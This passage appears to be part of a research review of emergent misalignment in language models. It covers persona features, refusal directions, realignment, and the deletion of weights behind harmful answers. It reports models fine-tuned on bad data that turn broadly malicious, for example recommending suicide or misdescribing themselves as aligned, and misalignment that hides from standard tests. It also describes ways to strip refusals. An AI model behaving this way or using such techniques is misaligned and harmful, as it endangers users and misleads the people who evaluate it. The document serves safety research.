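A smaller experiment by Soligo and colleagues complicates this. They produced emergent misalignment with an adapter, a small add-on to the model that could only add multiples of a single vector to the residual stream. The adapter could have learned the shared direction, but the vector it learned had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with that direction. By that measure, the shared direction accounts for 0.16% of the vector's squared length.

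Even so, that small part seems to matter. Removing the shared direction from the adapter's vector reduced misalignment by 30%, compared with 76% for removing it from the activations at the same layer. The changes the two directions caused in later layers were also more alike than the directions themselves, with a cosine similarity of 0.42. Two directions can therefore look unrelated where they enter the model and still have similar effects in later layers.

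#### Whether insecure code uses it

Most of this evidence comes from models trained on bad advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that training on insecure code has a different effect. (Li, Qiu and colleagues, who tested abliterated models on code review, are a separate group.) In Olmo 3.1 32B, the average cosine similarity between misalignment directions was 0.77 for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code.

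They then tried to repair the medical model by removing a direction from its activations:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

The insecure-code direction more than tripled the rate it was supposed to reduce. So a single direction doesn't control emergent misalignment in general, at least in this model.

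Part of the difference comes from the format of the training data. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code without changing its content. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from the rewritten data had a similarity of only 0.46 with the direction from the original data. Rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, also lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. A direction extracted from a fine-tuned model may therefore reflect the format of the training data as well as how harmful that data is.

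Li and colleagues also found that misalignment was strongest on prompts close to the training data. They measured the distance between the prompts and the training data in the activations of the model before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how evil a judge rated the fine-tuned model's answers. (The judge's scores agreed only moderately with human ones, with a correlation of about 0.6.) Before fine-tuning, the correlation between distance and evil ratings was close to zero. A general return to the pretrained model wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, but one would expect it if the model had learned something from the data and applied it most readily to similar prompts.

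#### Something already in the model

The learned behaviour may still depend on something the model already had. Nadaf had an aligned model read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and used the differences in activations to find a small subspace. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

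Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have blocked everything the fine-tuning taught, not only the spread to other topics. And because Nadaf took the subspace from an aligned model, we can't tell whether it formed in pretraining or later. The result does show that the malice didn't come entirely from fine-tuning. Other researchers have traced emergent misalignment to similar "persona" features.

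A model can represent malicious speakers without speaking as one by default, much as an author can write a villain. Pretraining may supply this representation, and fine-tuning on insecure code may then make the assistant speak as one of them. The distinction between a return and a new behaviour is therefore less sharp, since the behaviour may draw on pretraining even though the pretrained model never usually behaved that way.

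Evans's explanation for why the change spreads beyond code is that each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious, because a malicious assistant is more likely than a good one to write hidden security flaws. The model could fit the data by being malicious only when it writes code, but nothing in the data rewards it for staying good elsewhere. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues later added that the broad change is more stable and reaches a lower loss than one confined to the training topic.

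Blocking a known route to misalignment doesn't always prevent it. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with a penalty for strengthening a few features linked to misalignment. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced misalignment by 93% on average, with only a small effect on the intended task. Misalignment came back with much longer training, apparently through other features or layers.

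### How much alignment survives

Evans described a version of the model that wrote insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and it was misaligned only then too. If training on insecure code had erased alignment, the model should have behaved badly in every context. Its weights must therefore still have supported aligned behaviour.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a case in which misalignment depended on context even though nobody had trained the model to respond to particular prompts. Telling a model during insecure-code training that it was a malicious assistant made it less misaligned in standard tests afterwards, but some harmless system prompts still brought out misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

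Some of the aligned model's internal structure survives too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model with an honesty direction taken from the aligned version lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. Fine-tuning had also lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to at least 74.6%. The old direction still affected the misaligned model's behaviour, although it may have come from pretraining rather than alignment.

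Misaligned models don't describe themselves in a consistent way. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Of the resulting models that produced harmful answers, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems.

### Misalignment and the refusal direction

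Since the insecure-code model mostly refuses harmful requests, its misalignment direction should differ from the refusal direction. None of these studies compares the two directly. The closest comparison is by Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They found a direction for a compliant character by prompting models to act compliantly or not. That direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the two were far from opposite.

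Adding the compliant direction still lowered Llama's refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%. But more than half of the outputs were incoherent or only partly harmful, so the model often didn't fully comply even when it didn't refuse. When Zhong and Li removed the compliant direction again at layer 20, the refusal rate returned to 96.8%. Removing a random direction at a nearby layer didn't restore refusals.

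Measuring the angle between the misalignment and refusal directions would not settle whether they are independent, because a direction nearly perpendicular to refusal can still control it. Soligo and colleagues also used an adapter to show that nearly perpendicular directions can produce the same misalignment. A better test would be to add the misalignment direction to an aligned model and count how many harmful requests it refuses, then remove the refusal direction from an insecure-code model and count its malicious answers to neutral questions. If neither count changed, emergent misalignment and the loss of refusal would be separate changes inside the model as well as in its behaviour.

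## Models never trained to refuse

Another way to separate refusal from malice is to test a model that never learned to refuse. If refusal training keeps an assistant from being malicious, such a model should give malicious answers to innocent questions before anyone trains it on bad examples. An abliterated model won't work for this test because refusal training has already shaped its weights.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran the test at OpenAI on helpful-only versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini.

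### The helpful-only GPT-4o

To make its helpful-only GPT-4o, OpenAI first filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the assistant training data and trained the model on the rest. It then used a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to train the model to answer every request.

As well as leaving something out, the second step taught the model to answer requests that OpenAI's rules forbid, including requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions, so this step has a lot in common with harmful fine-tuning.

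Wang and colleagues tested the model on 44 prompts, including questions about health, its political beliefs and what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or if it promoted illegal or unethical acts, but not if it only expressed a wish for more power. This standard is stricter than the one Betley and colleagues used in the original insecure-code experiment, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

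The helpful-only model scored 7%. About half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide in response to an ordinary question about a personal problem. Most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The model showed no general malice across the other questions.

Even so, an average of 7% can hide a severe failure. Only four of the 44 prompts came from a vulnerable user. If the model recommended suicide only in response to those four, it did so in more than a third of its answers to them.

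Wang and colleagues think this behaviour spread from the helpful-only training. That is plausible, because the model had learned to supply the same kinds of content on request. The 7% may therefore come from rewarding harmful answers rather than from the missing refusal examples. To test this, a developer would have to leave out the refusal examples without rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests.

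The lack of refusal training did not by itself produce a broadly malicious model. We can't infer from this how a model with no alignment at all would behave, because the helpful-only GPT-4o had still learned from example conversations and from a reward model, and both teach a model to act as a useful assistant. Its good behaviour on most questions could come from that training or from pretraining.

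### What bad advice added

To create training data, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o then wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them.

Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these subjects made the ordinary GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

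The helpful-only GPT-4o also became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary model. Refusal training therefore gave the ordinary model no real protection against training on bad advice. Losing refusal training also can't be the main cause of the misalignment, because the helpful-only model never had any. It did have other assistant training, which the bad advice may have weakened.

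*Alignment Pretraining* found something similar in four open models with different pretraining data. Some were much less misaligned than others at the start, but all four became emergently misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three bad datasets.

Fine-tuning the helpful-only model on harmless human-written answers, or on code that cheats its tests, raised its misalignment score to as much as three times the original level. But most of the misaligned answers were of kinds the model had given before. Only reading the answers, therefore, would show whether a score of about 20% meant that a narrow fault had grown or that the model had become malicious in general.

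### When the model writes its own training answers

Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and a helpful-only version of it. They used reinforcement learning, in which the models wrote their own answers and a grader rewarded wrong advice or insecure code. Both versions became misaligned, but this time the helpful-only one became substantially more misaligned.

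Their explanation is that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. Suppose one in 50 of the helpful-only model's answers is malicious, compared with one in 5,000 of the safety-trained model's. Over 10,000 answers, reinforcement learning would have 200 malicious answers to strengthen in the first model and two in the second. In supervised fine-tuning, both models imitate the same 6,000 answers, so their starting behaviour matters less.

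This is a hypothesis, but it fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the source of the training answers matters more than the algorithm. The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues chose the latest saved version from each run that was still mostly coherent, so the models may have had different amounts of training, and because the helpful-only o3-mini still refused some kinds of request.

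The reinforcement-learning runs also suggest that the malice was not entirely new. A reward is a single number for each answer, so it carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues therefore infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the trained models mentioned playing a character such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" in their written reasoning.

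### Sparse autoencoders and the before-and-after comparison

To look for such a character inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of directions from a large learned collection:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

A feature is a direction d together with its strength f. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. In training, the autoencoder learns the directions that reproduce the model's activations most accurately under this limit.

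For example, a collection for a stream with two numbers per token might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. A sparse autoencoder would use the third direction alone because that takes fewer features. If that direction is active mainly on sarcastic text, a researcher can label it "sarcasm".

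OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million features, with 64 active for each token. OpenAI trained it on activations from the middle layer of the pretrained GPT-4o, using pretraining text.

The researchers then ran GPT-4o on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and averaged each feature's strength over the tokens. The change in feature i is

Δᵢ = (average fᵢ after) − (average fᵢ before).

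A feature that went from 0.2 to 1.4 would have a change of 1.2. They ranked the features by this change and kept the top 1,000.

A feature can become stronger without affecting what the model does, so the researchers tested these 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations to strengthen the feature, or subtracting one to weaken it. They looked for features that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when strengthened, and limited the multiple so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They selected the ten with the strongest effect. Weakening these features also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Finally, the researchers read the text on which each feature was most active to find out what it represented.

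### The toxic persona feature

The most powerful of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable people, including a Nazi pilot and fictional villains. It also responded strongly to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Several of the others were related to sarcasm.

Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in a model trained on wrong legal advice. So the feature can't be the only cause of the misalignment.

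Another experiment suggests why training on bad advice strengthens this feature. When the researchers strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, the model became better at predicting the wrong answers in every advice dataset and worse at predicting nearly all the correct ones. Strengthening the feature therefore directly helps the model fit the training data, but it also makes the model more broadly malicious.

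The autoencoder learned its features from the pretrained model, so the comparison could only describe fine-tuning as a change in the strength of those features. It would have missed any features that first formed during fine-tuning. The steering results show that existing features are enough to produce misalignment, but they don't rule out other changes during fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues dispute the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. They repeated their test of distance from the training data on ordinary models prompted to be evil. Models trained on insecure code were again less evil on prompts further from their training data, but the prompted models showed no consistent pattern, with correlations from −0.66 to +0.69. This is good evidence against a complete switch of character, but a fine-tuned model could still have a malicious character that appears more readily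 in some contexts than in others.

### Features that became weaker

Training on bad advice also weakened some features, which give more direct evidence on whether misalignment removes something from a model or adds something to it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) studied the 1,000 features that weakened most. Many of those that affected behaviour related to answering questions or giving advice. The feature that weakened most was most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the post calls it the assistant persona feature. Strengthening it again brought the misalignment score below 1% across the misaligned models and kept their answers coherent.

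Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore weakened GPT-4o's usual character and strengthened a malicious one. Steering the original model to strengthen the toxic persona feature made it misaligned, but steering it to weaken an assistant feature often had only a limited effect. This suggests that losing part of the assistant character is not enough to make a model malicious. However, the experiment weakened only one feature at a time, and weakening many at once might have a larger effect.

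### Replications on open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this work on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice in the same subject, to cancel out any changes that came from the subject alone. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were stronger in the misaligned models, while features for refusal, safety and the assistant's identity were weaker.

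Steering could both increase and reduce misalignment here too. Strengthening one jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening a feature for the assistant's role in a misaligned Llama model lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Only about a fifth of the features the researchers picked as likely causes produced misalignment, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

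Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. After fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and few were incoherent. With questions and answers based on random pages, 4.0% were misaligned at the same learning rate. One explanation they offer is that the persona forms in pretraining and fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant's role. The question-and-answer format would make that link, but the style of machine-written text could also explain the result.

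The weaker refusal features might suggest that these models had stopped refusing. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found little sign of this in eight open models that they fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and dangerous content, and expressed each increase as a share of the room left for it:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

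A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, for example. These are the averages for four of the models, with the change in refusals in percentage points:

| Model | Average Δ | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −4.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.0 |

Gemma behaved badly more often while also refusing slightly more often, which is hard to explain as a loss of refusal training. The refusal figures are averages, so they could hide larger falls on openly harmful requests. Some of the rise in Ministral's bad behaviour may also come from general damage to the model, because its scores on ordinary ability tests fell by 6.7 points.

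Qwen3.8 hardly changed. The researchers suggest that their training method reached only part of the model's unusual architecture, so the result may be weak evidence of how well it resists bad data in general. Insecure code also had a weak effect across the eight models. Their average rate of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions rounded to zero, although discrimination rose by 0.18 on the scale above.

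These studies provide evidence for persona features in other model families, but none of them used a helpful-only model, so they don't replicate OpenAI's comparison of models with and without safety training.

### What quick recovery shows

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on standard tests. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

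The model could hardly have learned from scratch how to answer questions about politics or a user's troubles from so few examples of secure code. Much of its aligned behaviour must therefore have survived the insecure-code training. As with relearning, though, recovery is weaker evidence that a general tendency survived than that a fact did.

It is less clear which part of alignment survived. Wang and colleagues measured whether the model stopped giving malicious answers, and the helpful-only GPT-4o also gave few of those. The recovery is therefore evidence that ordinary assistant behaviour survived, but little evidence that refusal training did. A more informative experiment would make the safety-trained and helpful-only versions misaligned with the same data, realign both on secure code, and then count how often each refuses harmful requests. Secure code contains no refusals, so if only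 the safety-trained version refused, its refusal training must have survived.

Self-descriptions also recover after realignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models rated themselves as more harmful when misaligned than before fine-tuning or after realignment. These ratings are weak evidence about the models' internal state, especially since Weckauff and colleagues found that some misaligned models describe themselves as aligned.

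By other measures, the recovery seems incomplete. After realignment on health advice, the toxic persona feature in Wang and colleagues' model was weaker but still above its original level. This model was also more likely to write insecure code than the one realigned on secure code. The researchers suggest that training on the original subject reverses more of the change, while training on another subject mainly suppresses its spread. Even after 180 steps of training on secure code, some bad behaviours in a broader set of tests had not returned to their original levels.

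*Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, and tested whether any misalignment remained when prompts resembled the insecure code data. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to fill in a code template, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under that prompt.

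That remainder is small, and far smaller than the misalignment left when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data in a single run. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o seemed aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the template prompt. Harmless training can therefore remove most of the misalignment or mostly hide it, depending on how the developer combines the data, and the standard questions don't distinguish these outcomes.

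Removing the malicious persona may be much harder than suppressing it. Nadaf tried three ways of editing it out of Qwen2.5-14B's weights after training, and the model still tended toward misalignment after each one. In the clearest case, about 97% of the internal structure that carried this tendency had re-formed inside the subspace the edit had cleared. The result comes from one model, but it makes sense if the persona was there before the bad training, because undoing that training would then leave it in place.

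## Finding and deleting the weights behind harmful answers

Most of the methods described so far remove a model's refusal, and the model then gives harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues studied what produces those answers. They searched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 Instruct (14 and 32 billion parameters) for individual weights that contribute to harmful answers, set those weights to zero, and measured what each model could still do.

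Deleting the weights behind harmful answers would wreck the model if everything else it does relied on the same weights. If harmful answers instead depend on a small, separate set, researchers can compare pretrained and aligned models to see whether alignment created that separation.

### Scoring and deleting weights

The researchers first collected harmful answers from a version of each model that no longer refused. For each answer they calculated the loss L, the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the answer. Each weight W then gets the score

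I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W,

averaged over all the answers. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about −I(W).

Suppose a weight is 2 and its gradient, ∂L/∂W, is −0.3. Its score is their product, −0.6, so deleting the weight raises the loss by about 0.6 and multiplies the probability of the harmful answer by about e^−0.6, or 0.55. This means the weight supports the harmful answer. If the gradient were +0.3, the score would be +0.6 and deleting the weight would make the answer more likely, so the weight must have been suppressing it. The method therefore deletes only weights with strongly negative scores.

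Harmful answers also need grammar and general knowledge, so some of these weights will matter for every task. To protect them, the researchers scored all the weights again on ordinary requests and spared any that ranked high on this second list. If weights A, B and C matter most for harmful answers, and C and D matter most for ordinary ones, the method deletes only A and B. The second ranking ignores the sign of each score, because a weight with a large influence in either direction may be important.

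The score is an estimate because it treats each weight separately and assumes that the gradient stays constant as the weight goes to zero. The way to test it is to delete the weights and see how the model changes.

If deleting a set of weights makes harmful answers rare, the model needed those weights to produce them, but they may not be enough on their own. Orgad and colleagues found that the model collapsed when they kept only these weights and deleted the rest.

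### What deletion removes

The deleted weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion. To get past refusal, the researchers began each reply with a compliant opening and let the model continue. After deletion, Llama's harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and the smaller Qwen's fell from 0.17 to zero. Both models lost about four percentage points on trivia questions.

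Part of this fall occurred because the altered models often went back to refusing despite the compliant opening. The researchers therefore ran a harder test in which they also removed the models' ability to refuse. On requests from the dataset they had used to choose the weights, deletion could cut harmfulness by 92% to 97% while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than ten points. On a separate set of requests, Llama's harmfulness score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the larger Qwen still scored 0.46. The results on the separate set are the better guide to new requests, and they suggest that the deleted weights matter a great deal but that models can produce some harmful answers without them.

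Because the altered models could not refuse harmful requests, they often responded with nonsense, such as one letter repeated many times. Deleting the weights had damaged their ability to write harmful answers but had not given them safe ones to write instead.

Deleting a random set of weights of the same number and size had almost no effect on harmful answers or anything else. Deleting the next-ranked weights reduced harmfulness, but by less than deleting the top-ranked ones, so there is no sharp boundary between the important weights and the rest. When the researchers tried to delete the weights behind factual recall, harmful answers and factual accuracy declined together, which shows that the method can't isolate every ability.

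Orgad and colleagues also found that deleting weights chosen using one type of harm, such as malware, greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Before choosing the weights, they removed any request that overlapped with the type of harm they planned to test. The weight sets for different harms overlapped substantially with one another but hardly at all with the set for trivia questions. This agrees with Kabir and Tiganj's finding that training on one category of harm made models harmful in every category.

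Deleting the weights had clear side effects. The altered Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The smaller Qwen began apologising in 73.0% of its replies to such questions, though it usually went on to answer. Some of the deleted weights must normally suppress refusal, and the deletion is less precise than it appears from the trivia scores.

Si, Li and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* with a different way of scoring weights. They removed parameters tied to unsafe behaviour without using gradients, and unsafe output fell substantially with little loss of general ability.

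### Impairing refusal and harmful answers separately

In neuroscience, a double dissociation is a pair of injuries in which one damages ability A but not B, and the other damages B but not A. A single injury that damages only A is weaker evidence that the abilities use separate mechanisms, since B might survive only because it is easier.

Orgad and colleagues looked for this pattern by deleting either the harmful-answer weights or the weights behind refusal. They used two methods to find the refusal weights, so the last column of the table gives a range. Each model also had to judge whether requests were harmful and explain what made the harmful ones harmful. The explanations were scored from 1 to 5.

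| Model | Measure | Original | Harmful-answer weights deleted | Refusal weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Refused harmful requests | 85% | 99% | 6–11% |
| | Called harmful requests harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| | Called harmless requests harmful | 2% | 32% | 39–63% |
| | Quality of explanations | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.0–3.8 |
| Qwen 14B | Refused harmful requests | 100% | 100% | 4–19% |
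| | Called harmful requests harmful | 99% | 90% | 18–63% |
| | Called harmless requests harmful | 0% | 8% | 0–12% |
| | Quality of explanations | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.4–3.7 |

Refusal and harmful answers showed a double dissociation, in that deleting the harmful-answer weights did not eliminate refusal, and deleting the refusal weights did not eliminate harmful answers, which still scored between 0.64 and 0.78 for harmfulness.

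Most of a model's ability to recognise harm seems to survive the deletion of its harmful-answer weights, as it did in studies of activations, but its judgement becomes less reliable. Models without these weights refused so readily that the researchers had to begin their replies for them before they would judge or explain a request. Even then, Llama called almost a third of harmless requests harmful.

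Deleting refusal weights did more damage to these judgements. After one deletion, Qwen generated the explanation that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. Removing refusal can therefore also damage a model's ability to explain why a request is harmful, at least when it is done by deleting weights.

Harmful answers depend on very few weights, but those weights are spread across much of the model. In Llama, the researchers had to delete them from a block of half the layers to match the effect of deleting them everywhere, and in the Qwen models even half wasn't enough. By contrast, deleting the refusal weights in just five to seven neighbouring layers removed refusal as effectively as deleting them throughout the model.

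### Earlier work on safety weights

The search for sparse safety weights began with the weights behind refusals. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a model that matter for its safety but not for its general usefulness. These parts made up about 3% of the parameters, or 2.5% of the ranks when the researchers split weight matrices into simpler components. Removing them made the models unsafe with little effect on their usefulness.

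The percentages depend heavily on the method, so comparing 3% with Orgad and colleagues' 0.001% doesn't show that harmful answers depend on far fewer weights than refusal does. Orgad and colleagues achieved a similar loss of refusal by deleting about 2,600 times fewer weights than Wei and colleagues' method, and in Llama the two sets of weights overlapped by only 0.02%.

Deleting either of two almost entirely different sets of weights can mostly remove refusal, so neither set can be the only place where the model stores it. Likewise, the harmful-answer weights may not be the only ones behind harmful answers, especially since deleting the next-ranked weights also had some effect.

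Wei and colleagues also found that restricting how much the safety-critical parts could change did not protect models from harmful fine-tuning that takes few resources. Harmful fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to reverse the weights that refusal depends on, and may work by strengthening compliance elsewhere in the model. This is further evidence that training a model toward harm can differ from undoing its alignment, even when both stop it from refusing.

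### When harmful answers become separable

To find out whether alignment creates the separation, Orgad and colleagues repeated the deletions on pretrained models and on successive versions of OLMo 3 7B. They varied the number of weights they deleted and measured how much harmfulness they could remove for a given loss of trivia accuracy. If harmful answers depend on separate weights, harmfulness should fall sharply before accuracy does.

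The table gives the largest percentage reduction in harmfulness achieved with a loss of no more than ten points of accuracy. All the models received a compliant opening. The last column shows the result when the researchers also removed refusal, which they did only for the assistant versions.

| OLMo 3 7B after | Refusal left in place | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 47.1 | – |
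| Mid-training | 54.7 | – |
| Training on long texts | 77.6 | – |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| Preference tuning | 98.0 | 94.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 95.6 |

Refusals account for much of the change in the middle column and make it look gradual. After deletion, the instruction-tuned model's rate of refusals and warnings rose from 46% to 96%. With refusal removed, deletion reduced harmfulness by only 38.5% in that model, but by 94.1% in the next version. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment first teaches a model to refuse and later concentrates its harmful answers in a small set of weights.

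This result depends on how much accuracy the models are allowed to lose. An earlier version of the paper limited the loss to 10% of each model's original accuracy, or four to five points. Under that limit, the reductions with refusal removed were 29.2% after instruction fine-tuning, 36.6% after preference tuning and 29.3% after reinforcement learning. The large difference between the training stages appears only when the limit is slightly looser.

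Preference tuning is the first stage at which the separation goes beyond refusal, but it may not be the cause. Each version of OLMo builds on all the training of the earlier ones, so more training of any kind could have produced the change. Orgad and colleagues say that settling this would take a more controlled experiment. The number of safety examples probably doesn't explain the change, because instruction fine-tuning used about five times as many as preference tuning in the version of the recipe that *Alignment Pretraining* followed.

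Results from other models give some support. With refusal removed and the same ten-point limit, deletion reduced harmfulness by 97.0% in the aligned Llama but only 39.7% in Mistral 7B Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training. The pretrained Qwen models are less informative. Their harmful answers were already separable, but they often refused, so they may have seen alignment data during pretraining. Size also matters, since the researchers couldn't separate harmful answers from general ability in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

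### Reversing alignment after this change

If alignment has reorganised how a model produces harmful answers, removing refusal lets the model use the reorganised mechanism but doesn't restore the earlier one. The resulting model may therefore differ from the pretrained model, even if both answer the same harmful requests.

The most direct comparison is between the pretrained and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which both gave harmful answers before any weights were deleted. The pretrained model scored 0.66 for harmfulness when given a compliant opening, and the aligned model scored 0.79 after its refusal was removed and it was given the same opening. Deleting harmful-answer weights reduced harmfulness by 57.2% in the pretrained model and 97.0% in the aligned one, with accuracy losses of up to ten points.

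Assistant training alone probably doesn't explain the gap. It might explain part of it, since the pretrained model isn't an assistant. But the instruction-tuned OLMo and Mistral models are assistants, and their harmful answers were hard to separate once refusal was gone.

Orgad and colleagues removed refusal by deleting weights, so someone would need to repeat the comparison on an abliterated model, whose refusal direction has been projected out. The result would probably be the same, because projecting out that direction doesn't target the weights that produce the answer. Orgad and colleagues' result is also consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' failure to find a linear safety subspace, because scattered weights can have a large effect without forming one of the main directions of a weight change.

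### Rebuilding harmful answers by fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning can partly reverse the deletion. Orgad and colleagues trained the altered models on a few dozen harmful answers, and the models regained much of their harmfulness score. That few examples could hardly have taught them the facts needed to answer the test requests, so most of that knowledge must have survived the deletion.

The recovered answers were often less useful than they looked. A judge model rated how much each answer would help someone with bad intentions, from 1 to 10. Models given the same fine-tuning without any deletion had a median score of 9. The models with deleted weights received more low scores because they often imitated the form of a harmful answer but left out the substance. When asked to design a tool for writing fake reviews, one of these models gave only a name and a short description. The ordinary scorer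 gave this answer 0.81, compared with 0.95 for a full specification.

Harmful fine-tuning can therefore rebuild part of the ability to write harmful answers, which removing refusal can't do. We don't know whether it repairs the old mechanism or builds a new one. Scoring the weights again after fine-tuning would help show whether the model still depends on the same parts of the network. Any damaged model might write emptier answers, so it would also help to fine-tune a model that had lost the same amount of general ability from a different deletion.

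### Whether emergent misalignment uses the same weights

Earlier and later accounts of this research seem to disagree about emergent misalignment. The abstract of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, listed by the ICML conference, states that the compression of harmful abilities into few weights "explains emergent misalignment". If all kinds of harm share a few weights, training that uses those weights in one subject could spread misbehaviour to others. The abstract also states that deleting "harm generation weights in a narrow domain" substantially reduces emergent misalignment. The abstract listed by the ICLR conference, under the title *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, makes the same argument.

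In their main experiment on emergent misalignment, Orgad and colleagues deleted different weights from the ones behind harmful compliance. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, then found the weights that helped the copy give such advice. They deleted those weights from the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice, and then fine-tuned it.

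The altered models gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects, and deleting a random set of weights didn't have this effect. In most cases, deleting weights found with one kind of bad advice also reduced the misalignment caused by another kind. The models still learned to give the bad advice itself about as well as unaltered ones did, so deletion had limited how far the behaviour spread. Deletion sometimes had harmful side effects. For example, the smaller Qwen became significantly worse at coding after the extreme-sports weights were deleted.

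In the latest version of the paper, the researchers also test the broader reading by deleting the weights behind harmful compliance and then fine-tuning the models on bad advice. The deletion reduced misalignment in only some cases, and by much less than deleting the bad-advice weights did. In the latest abstract, the researchers no longer claim that compression explains emergent misalignment, only that a sparse set of parameters contributes to it and that this set overlaps substantially between subjects.

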